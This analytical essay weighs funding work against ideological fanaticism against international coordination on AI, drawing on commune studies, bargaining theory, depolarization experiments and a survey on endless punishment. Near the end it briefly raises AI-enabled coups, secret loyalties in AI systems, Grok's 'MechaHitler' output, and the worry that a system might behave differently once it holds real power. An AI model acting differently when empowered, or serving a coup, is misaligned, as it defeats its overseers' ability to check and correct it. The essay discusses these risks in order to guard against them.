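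Religious communes demanded more than twice as many sacrifices from their members as secular ones did. Among the religious communes, those that demanded more lasted longer, but demanding more did not help secular communes last. Sacrifice seems to have held a group together mainly when its members believed the sacrifice was sacred.

This is decent evidence that devotion helps a group survive, though strict communes may simply have attracted people who would have stayed anyway. It isn't evidence that hatred or violence helps. The Shakers, whose communities were among the longest-lasting, were pacifists. They also banned sex, so they could grow only by taking in outsiders, and today hardly any are left.

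A commune needs proof of loyalty because it can't see what a new member wants. If developers learned to give AI systems the goals they intended, a moderate government could have an AI army as tireless and obedient as any fanatic's, and devotion would no longer be an advantage. If developers can't do this reliably, people who would never betray the cause will remain valuable as guards and supervisors.

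### Threats, coups and few limits

Fanatics can use methods that others refuse. Iran sent child soldiers forward in human waves, and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme. North Korea spends about a quarter of its output on its military and nuclear programme, although many of its people are malnourished. But its economy produces only about $30 billion a year, so the United States could match that spending with less than 0.03% of its own output.

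Althaus and his co-authors acknowledge that cruel experiments on prisoners have not given fanatical regimes any large advantage so far. They worry that this could change with digital minds. If such minds worked harder when made to suffer, fanatical regimes could gain an advantage because decent rivals would refuse to copy the method.

A fanatic's threats are also easier to believe than a moderate's. Most people would take a threat of nuclear war more seriously from a hateful zealot than from a friendly prime minister. But a fanatic's promises are harder to believe, because he thinks the other side deserves punishment. This makes it harder to reach a deal that both sides would prefer to war.

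Overconfidence also makes compromise harder. Suppose two states are fighting over territory worth 100 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would suffer losses worth 20 whether it won or not. Each can expect 30 from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gave each more than 30. Now suppose one state believes that God has raised its chance of victory to 95%. It expects 75 from war and won't accept less, while its rival still won't accept less than 30. No split of 100 can satisfy both, so they fight. If the territory is a holy site that neither side will divide whatever it is offered, they may fight even when they agree about the odds.

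Fanatics often lose the wars this produces. ISIS had a budget of perhaps $2 billion when it fought a coalition backed by the United States, which spends hundreds of billions on its military. AI might help each side make promises the other could check, but a ruler who sees compromise as betrayal would not want them.

Fanatics may be good at seizing power. Lenin, Mao and the leaders of the Iranian revolution all took power by force, and the essay suggests that certainty and loyalty make fanatics both more eager to attempt coups and better at them. But these examples leave out failed attempts, such as Hitler's 1923 coup, so they can't show whether fanatics succeed more often than others.

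Althaus and his co-authors concede that fanatics might be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup. They are more worried about what a fanatic would do after winning. AI could let plotters take over through manipulation, with little violence and few helpers, which would reduce the value of a devoted following. It would make coups easier for people without followers, whether cynics or fanatics.

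### Birth rates and patience

The political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued in *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010) that strict religious groups will make up a growing share of the population because they have more children and keep most of them in the faith. Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews are one of his main examples, and more recent figures from the Israel Democracy Institute support his argument. Ultra-Orthodox women have about 6.4 children each, down from 7.5 twenty years ago but still far more than other Israeli women, and the group now makes up about 14% of Israel's population. Researchers at Elizabethtown College estimate that the number of Amish in North America grew from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 400,000 in 2024.

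These communities are strict, which is different from being fanatical, and the Amish refuse to fight at all. High birth rates seem to depend on keeping children close to the community, not on being ready to use violence. Fanatical governments don't reliably produce large families either. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, women have an average of about 4.8 children in Afghanistan, but only about 1.8 in North Korea and 1.7 in Iran.

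Growing through births is also slow. If the Amish keep doubling every twenty years, they will need about 160 years to pass 100 million. Once machines do most of the work, a larger population will add little to a group's economic or military power, though it would still count in elections or if everyone got an equal share of the stars. If people learned to copy minds, a group could multiply in days, and Althaus and his co-authors suspect that fanatics would be especially keen to do so.

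Fanatics may also plan further ahead than elected leaders, who face voters every few years. North Korea worked on nuclear weapons for decades while its people went hungry. In the economists' theorem about who keeps their wealth, such patience is an advantage, but false certainty can outweigh it, as it did for the monastery that misjudged its harvests. Fanatics can also be impatient, and according to the essay, Hitler and Mao were at times rather impatient in practice.

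The evidence doesn't show that competition generally favours fanatics, but it gives little reason to expect competition to eliminate them soon. AI could weaken some of their advantages, such as devotion and high birth rates, and some of their handicaps, such as the loss of scientists. Intolerance and bad judgement will probably still weaken fanatical movements, but only over time. Althaus and his co-authors therefore think fanatics' prospects get worse the longer it takes to develop AI that can match people at every task. If fanatics controlled such AI first, their handicaps might never defeat them.

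### A small share for good

Fanatics could also end up between extinction and world domination, permanently holding a small part of a world divided among several powers. In January 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 74% chance that the arrival of transformative AI would leave the world divided among several powers, up from 67% the previous August.

A fanatical regime in such a world would have to survive opposition from its own people. Popular protest has brought down many governments, but not the most totalitarian ones. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. AI could make rebellion even harder through surveillance and loyal machine soldiers, and a ruler who didn't age might never face a succession struggle.

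The regime would also need its neighbours to leave it alone. They might do so because attacking it would do them too much harm, as with North Korea today, or because they believed other cultures should govern themselves. They might even support the regime against a common enemy. In space, where defenders may have a large advantage, a small territory could be even safer.

New movements could also replace those that die out. Less than 25 years passed between the founding of the Nazi Party and the Holocaust, and the upheaval of the AI transition could create the desperation in which such movements grow. Competition could keep removing fanatical movements without eliminating them all, as with harmful copying errors.

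### Who wants endless punishment

The harm a small fanatical territory would do depends on what its rulers want. Althaus and his co-authors asked people in six countries to rate their agreement with three statements about endless punishment on a seven-point scale. The first was that if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". The other two were that the world should have a system for inflicting unbearable, endless pain on people who deserve it, and that the respondent would create such a system if they could.

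The table counts only survey respondents who agreed, chose "forever" as the length of the punishment, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves it.

| Statement | United States, United Kingdom and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

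The researchers analysed only about 35% of their respondents, or 1,084 people. They removed people who failed either of two attention checks, did not report answering honestly, or gave an impossible age. They also removed anyone whose answers implied that well over 100% of humanity deserved either a very happy life or eternal pain. In Pakistan only 13% of the sample remained. A stricter filter left 748 people overall and gave similar but slightly lower results.

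Answers to single questions were much less reliable than the combined measure. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that people should create hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. The essay suggests that some respondents may have read quickly and answered as if asked whether they disapproved of evil people. Others may have valued hell as a deterrent.

Even a sincere believer in hell might never try to build one. Christianity and Islam both leave that judgement to God, and most believers would consider a man-made hell blasphemous. However, the usual reply that survey answers take little effort may be less reassuring in future, because a person with a sufficiently powerful AI system might be able to create a hell as easily as they answer a survey.

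Energy would hardly limit fanatical movements. At ten kilowatts a person, the output of one star like the Sun could support about 4 × 10^22 people, hundreds of billions of times as many as have ever lived. A group with 1% of the galaxy would control a billion or more stars. The harm would depend mostly on whether its rulers wanted to punish particular enemies or as many victims as possible. But Althaus and his co-authors warn against trying to remove fanatics from power regardless of the consequences, because the attempt could itself lead to war.

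### Conquerors without a creed

One reader of the essay objected that people can commit atrocities without much ideology. The reader argued that the Mongols did not think their enemies were evil and simply wanted an empire, so eliminating fanaticism would prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan.

The authors replied that such a wand might have prevented, or at least reduced, eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. They also said Genghis Khan may have believed heaven had destined him to rule the world. The reader found the Genghis Khan example weak because the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions, and compared ideology to a small rider on an elephant that would trample just as many people without him. But the reader blamed ideology for Stalin's Great Purge, and the authors added the Holocaust and China's Cultural Revolution as examples.

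The count of atrocities can't settle whether competition favours fanatical movements, because it starts in 1800. It leaves out the Mongol conquests and most of the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, each of which killed over 15 million people by the essay's own figures. More importantly, the Mongol example weakens the hope that competition will produce a gentler world. Competition harsh enough to remove fanatics could replace them with conquerors, who can be as ruthless without the disadvantages of dogma and intolerance. The Mongols let their subjects keep their gods and used engineers from the peoples they had defeated.

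The authors mainly answer that "pure conquerors" have no reason to want anyone to suffer forever and would be open to trade. An earlier essay, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, and the discussion below it explain how such a trade might work. Suppose a conqueror's cruel method of training AI systems makes his economy 5% more productive than a humane one would. People who care about the victims could offer him resources worth 6% of its output to switch, and he would gain by accepting. The same offer would probably fail with a ruler who wanted the suffering for its own sake.

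This is a good reason to fear fanatics more than conquerors as a source of agential s-risks, but it is less reassuring about suffering that people cause as a by-product, because the trade happens only if somebody cares enough to give something up for it. A commenter on the earlier essay noted that factory farming made meat cheaper but morally worse, and that technology could produce similar trade-offs. The essay's author agreed that technological progress gives no strong reason to expect better morals.

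The reader who raised the Mongols blamed atrocities mainly on imbalances of power and wanted to give weaker groups the means to fight back. The authors answered that wars are more likely when rivals are evenly matched, and that the years of American dominance from about 1990 to 2015 were unusually peaceful. They thought the values of whoever holds power matter most. The reader replied that any ruler's values can drift, so it's dangerous to depend on them. Spreading power more evenly would make it harder for a conqueror like Genghis Khan to build an empire, but it would also make it harder to stop fanatics from doing as they like within their own small territory.

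## Reducing fanaticism or building coordination

The two colleagues at the foundation have to spend their budget even though neither can prove how far competition will decide which values last. Suppose both mainly want to reduce s-risks and have one grant to give, either to a programme against fanaticism or to a team that works on agreements between rival countries and AI developers. They can use a small model to work out how confident they would need to be in selection for the team to be the better choice.

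### A decision model

The table uses invented values. They stand for how much the grant would reduce s-risks, with 1.0 as the best result.

| Grant pays for | If inheritance dominates | If selection dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Work against fanaticism | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Work on coordination | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Work against fanaticism is still worth 0.2 under selection because the starting mix of values might decide a close contest. Work on coordination is worth 0.3 under inheritance because avoiding a war helps whichever values last. It is worth 0.4 under selection because an agreement that held would be worth 0.8 but has only an even chance of holding.

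Let p be the probability that selection dominates. The expected values are then

work against fanaticism = 1.0 × (1 − p) + 0.2 × p = 1 − 0.8p

work on coordination = 0.3 × (1 − p) + 0.4 × p = 0.3 + 0.1p

Work against fanaticism and work on coordination are worth the same when p, the probability that selection dominates, is 0.7 divided by 0.9, or about 78%. If the colleagues think p is 50%, work against fanaticism is worth 0.60 and work on coordination 0.35. At 90%, work on coordination is worth more, at 0.39 compared with 0.28. If an agreement were certain to hold, work on coordination would be worth 0.3 + 0.5p, and the break-even probability would fall to about 54%.

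Both thresholds are high. If selection dominates only when all four of the sceptic's premises are true, and she gives each an independent 80% chance, she is only 41% confident that it dominates. At that level of confidence, even she should fund the work against fanaticism.

But the numbers are guesses, so the next table shows how much the answer changes when we halve or double each input and keep the others fixed. A break-even of 100% means that coordination is never the better choice.

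| Input | Break-even if halved | Break-even if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Fanaticism work under inheritance (1.0) | 50% | 89% |
| Fanaticism work under selection (0.2) | 70% | 100% |
| Both values of fanaticism work | 40% | 100% |
| Coordination work under inheritance (0.3) | 81% | 67% |
| Chance that an agreement holds (50%) | 100% | 54% |

The value of coordination under inheritance makes the least difference. The chance that an agreement holds matters much more, because at 25% or less the sceptic's team is never the better choice. The success of the programme against fanaticism matters at least as much. If it achieved a third of what the model assumes, the break-even would drop to about 9%. If it achieved less than 30%, coordination would be better whatever the colleagues believed about selection. They might therefore learn more from evidence on whether anyone can reduce fanaticism than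 from another year of arguing about competition.

### Why fanatics are hard to bargain with

The model also assumes that the two kinds of work don't affect each other, which is probably false. The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why states fight wars when fighting destroys things they could have divided. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* draws on his answer and later work to list five causes of war, and argues that fanaticism makes four of them worse. The exception is secrecy about each side's strength and resolve, which gives states a reason to bluff whether or not their leaders are fanatics.

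Sacred values, which people refuse to trade for anything, can rule out a compromise, as overconfidence can. The Al-Aqsa Mosque, the third holiest site in Islam, stands on the Temple Mount, the holiest site in Judaism, and neither side can accept payment for giving up its claim. A few fanatics can also block a deal that most people would accept. In 1995 Yigal Amir, a Jewish fanatic, assassinated the Israeli prime minister, who had been willing to compromise.

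Offering money can make conflicts over sacred values harder to resolve. *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reported experiments with Palestinian and Israeli participants. Adding a material incentive to a compromise over something people held sacred increased violent opposition to it. Opposition decreased when the other side made a symbolic concession over one of its own sacred values. Similarly, a family that refuses to sell its grandfather's grave to a developer may be angrier if he doubles the price, but an apology might calm them.

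*What Sustains Wars*, which draws on behavioural and brain studies of committed fighters, warns that programmes focused on buying off extremists could backfire. This makes paying a cruel ruler to stop look less promising. Symbolic concessions, however, can require few material resources. *Reframing Sacred Values*, based partly on surveys of three publics in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and interviews with leaders, suggests several ways to reach agreement when sacred values are at stake. Few people yet regard limits on AI as sacred, so it may be easier to negotiate them now than after national leadership in AI has become a point of honour.

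Distrust can prevent a deal even between states that agree about the odds and hold nothing sacred. In the earlier example, two evenly matched states disputed territory worth 100, and each could expect 30 from a war after losses of 20. Now suppose one is growing faster and will have a 90% chance of winning in ten years. By then, the slower state would expect a war to leave it 10 worse off, so it would have to accept almost any offer. The growing state promises to share the territory equally forever, and both would gain if it kept its word. But if the slower state doesn't believe the promise, it does better by attacking now. A government that expects a rival's AI to pull ahead could reason the same way.

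A fanatical rival's promises are especially hard to believe. Ordinary people usually want peace more than their rulers do, which commonly restrains war, but fanaticism can remove that restraint. For example, tens of thousands of people from more than eighty countries voluntarily travelled to Syria to join ISIS.

If having fewer fanatics makes agreements more durable, part of the value of those agreements should count towards the programme against fanaticism. Suppose the programme raised the chance that an agreement holds from 50% to 55%. If somebody else was working on the agreement, this would add 0.04 to the programme's value under selection and raise the break-even from 78% to 81%. If the programme raised the chance to 75%, the break-even would reach 100%. Only a large effect on bargaining would change the colleagues' decision.

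### Agreements between enemies

The sceptic can reply that rivals don't need to share values to make a deal. The United States and the Soviet Union were ideological enemies, but both supported the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because the spread of nuclear weapons threatened them. Only nine states have such weapons today. The two countries also later reached an agreement on long-range missiles.

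These governments all wanted to survive, which is not true of every movement. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to start a global pandemic to "redeem" humanity, so nobody could have used the threat of disaster to bargain with it. But most governments, including very dogmatic ones, would rather survive than destroy their enemies and themselves. Wanting to survive is a much lower standard than moderation, which is evidence against the idea that a country must become less hateful before it can sign a useful treaty.

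Moderation might even be a disadvantage against an immoderate rival. A foundation can bring activists together in Ohio but not in Pyongyang, so its work will mostly reduce fanaticism in countries that are already fairly open. Althaus and his co-authors cite a figure that full democracies spend about 40% less on their armed forces, on average, than authoritarian regimes do. They call the peaceful outlook of liberal societies laudable but think it leaves those societies vulnerable to belligerent regimes. They mention Neville Chamberlain's failed attempt to appease Hitler as a warning against naive cooperation.

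This danger seems real but limited. People can stop hating their neighbours who vote for another party and still want a strong army. Liberal democracies also produce about three times as much as the rest of the world, so they could spend a 40% smaller share of their output on defence than the rest of the world does and still outspend it by about 80%. This advantage would disappear if a fanatical regime obtained much better AI.

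Coordination can also reduce fanaticism. By the essay's crude count, more than 70% of major revolutions between 1900 and 2010 took place during conflicts between great powers or as a direct result of them. Defeat in the First World War left many Germans with resentment that Hitler could exploit. In the 1980s the United States armed Islamist fighters in Afghanistan to weaken the Soviet Union, and some of them later formed the Taliban and Al-Qaeda. A treaty that kept great powers at peace might therefore prevent more fanaticism than a programme aimed at fanatics.

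### What attempts to reduce hostility have achieved

Researchers have tested something close to the reformer's plan to bring hostile activists together. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* describes an experiment in which supporters of opposing parties talked to each other about their perfect day. Their hostility fell by as much as it had risen over roughly two decades, but the effect was gone within three months. Even at first, the conversations didn't seem to improve a broad range of attitudes that matter for holding politicians to account. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* reports that discussions in Britain raised sympathy for the other side's supporters by 1.19 points on an 11-point scale immediately afterwards.

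Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. They invited ideas from academics and campaigners, received 252, and tested 25 of them online on 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans. They measured animosity by asking participants how warmly they felt towards the other party's supporters and how much of 50 cents they would give to one of them.

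Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced animosity. The average reduction was 5.0 points on a 100-point scale, enough to undo about eight years of the recent increase. The most effective treatment, a video in which pairs of British people with opposing views get to know each other, reduced animosity by 10.5 points. An article that described most Americans as an "exhausted majority" tired of political conflict worked almost as well.

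The treatments had much less effect on the attitudes closest to fanaticism. Only six reduced support for undemocratic practices, and five reduced support for violence against the other party, by at most 2.8 points. Support for violence started at 10.8 points, compared with 68.1 for animosity, so it had less room to fall. But the treatments that reduced animosity most were no more likely to reduce support for violence. The correlation between the two effects was −0.02, while academics surveyed beforehand had predicted 0.46 on average.

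Four treatments increased support for undemocratic practices, and three of those also reduced animosity. A video that described the collapse of democracy in other countries and ended with the 2021 attack on the US Capitol reduced support for undemocratic practices but increased support for violence by 2.3 points. The increase came from the most conservative Republicans.

About two weeks later, Voelkel and colleagues questioned 8,644 participants again. They retested ten of the treatments that had reduced animosity, and six still had a significant effect. On average, 32% of the original reduction remained. If fading continued at that rate, an initial drop of 10 points would shrink to about 0.1 after eight weeks. But the fading may slow down, as the narrowing of the gap between East and West German opinion did, so more of the reduction could last. The researchers were looking for promising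 strategies and didn't expect one short online session to change anyone permanently.

Later work gives little reason to expect much more. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) combined results for 77 treatments from 25 published studies and found an average reduction of 5.4 points that faded within two weeks. Sean Westwood, its senior author, blames political and media systems that reward outrage. In Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), he says, "This isn't a problem that can be fixed at the grassroots level alone."

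In *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA*, Fetchenhauer, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether the megastudy's best video also changes how people treat each other. They used a game in which one player can keep $2.50 or send it to a partner. A partner who receives the money keeps it and decides whether the sender gets $3.75 or nothing, a choice that doesn't affect the partner's own payoff.

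In an earlier round without the video, 34% of players chose nothing for a sender from the opposing party, compared with 8% for one from their own. Many of them thought this was the right thing to do. About 1,000 people then took part in the test of the video. Of those who watched it, 22% harmed an opponent in this way, compared with 28.5% of those who didn't. But viewers were not significantly more willing to send money to an opponent, and their liking for opponents rose much less than in the megastudy. The video may make people a little less spiteful, but the test is weak evidence that less animosity leads to the trust an agreement needs.

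Most people in these experiments were ordinary voters, and disliking the other party is very different from fanaticism. Fanatics are probably harder to change. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* describes sacred values as highly stable and difficult to influence socially. It also cites evidence that excluding people who identify strongly with a group can make them more extreme on the group's behalf, so shaming fanatics could backfire.

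Changes to political rules might last longer than changes in people's feelings. The political scientist Lee Drutman, whom Althaus and his co-authors cite, recommends proportional representation for the United States, because a party that calls all the others evil will struggle to find coalition partners. But Weimar Germany had proportional representation, and the combined vote of Communists and Nazis still rose from 13% in 1928 to 56% in 1933. Electoral reform may help in calmer times, but we can't rely on it in a crisis as severe as the one the AI transition might cause.

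### Measures that serve both aims

The foundation has options besides changing people's minds and negotiating treaties. Althaus and his co-authors think that measures aimed directly at AI probably achieve more than cultural and political work, where they found no option that was exceptionally important, tractable and neglected. They are especially keen on preventing coups that use AI, controlling access to advanced chips, and making AI systems themselves less fanatical. They also favour better security for model weights, the numbers that training produces, since anyone who copies a model's weights has the model.

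These measures only need to keep fanatics from getting control of very capable AI, not change their minds. They could also help with agreements, because if outsiders can steal the best models, a treaty between the main developers will soon have to cover many more actors, including some who would never sign.

| Measure | If inheritance dominates | If selection dominates | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
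| Bringing partisans together | Could improve the starting mix | Could matter near a tipping point | Effects fade quickly |
| Preventing coups | Stops a small group from imposing its values | Keeps several parties able to make an agreement | Whoever controls the AI may change its rules |
| Securing model weights | Keeps capable AI from fanatical regimes | Limits how many actors an agreement must cover | Protects the leader's advantage, even if the leader is dangerous |
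| Controlling chips | Slows fanatical regimes down | Gives inspectors something physical to count | May increase tension with China |
| Shaping the character of AI systems | Passes on better values directly | Gives cooperative systems a larger starting share | Later owners or competition may change it |

Researchers at Forethought recommend that developers write rules forbidding their AI systems to assist in coups, and that these rules override orders from company executives or government officials. Auditors would check the systems for secret loyalties to particular people. Sharing access to the most capable systems more widely would also make it harder for a small group to act alone.

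Security needs the most urgent attention because a theft can't be undone. An analysis by the research organisation RAND, cited in the essay, found AI companies unprepared for the most capable attackers, such as governments. But copying is also one of the main things that stops a leading developer from gaining a decisive lead, so better security would make such a lead more likely. That is a good reason to combine security with protection against coups in the leading country.

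In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic and racist messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Developers can influence an AI system's character by training it to follow written principles such as honesty and compassion. Removing all fanatical writing from its training data seems less promising, since filtering works poorly and a system that knows nothing about fanaticism can't argue against it. Tests for hatred and a wish to punish could catch behaviour like Grok's before release, but a system might still behave differently once it had real power.

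A measure that works whether inheritance or selection dominates is attractive. Suppose one is worth 0.6 in both cases, a value as invented as the others. It is always worth more than work on coordination, which is worth at most 0.4 in the original model, and it is worth more than work against fanaticism whenever selection is more than 50% likely to dominate. The foundation could then choose reasonably without settling the argument between its two colleagues.

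Althaus and his co-authors based their ranking on judgement, not measurement, and they call most of their recommendations tentative. They add that many of the AI measures need political will and a competent government. A legislature deadlocked by hostility between parties may fail to pass a law on chip security that both parties support. The reformer could therefore still spend part of the budget on politics, but he would do better to help officials and lawmakers from rival parties agree on these few measures than to try to reduce hostility among millions of voters.
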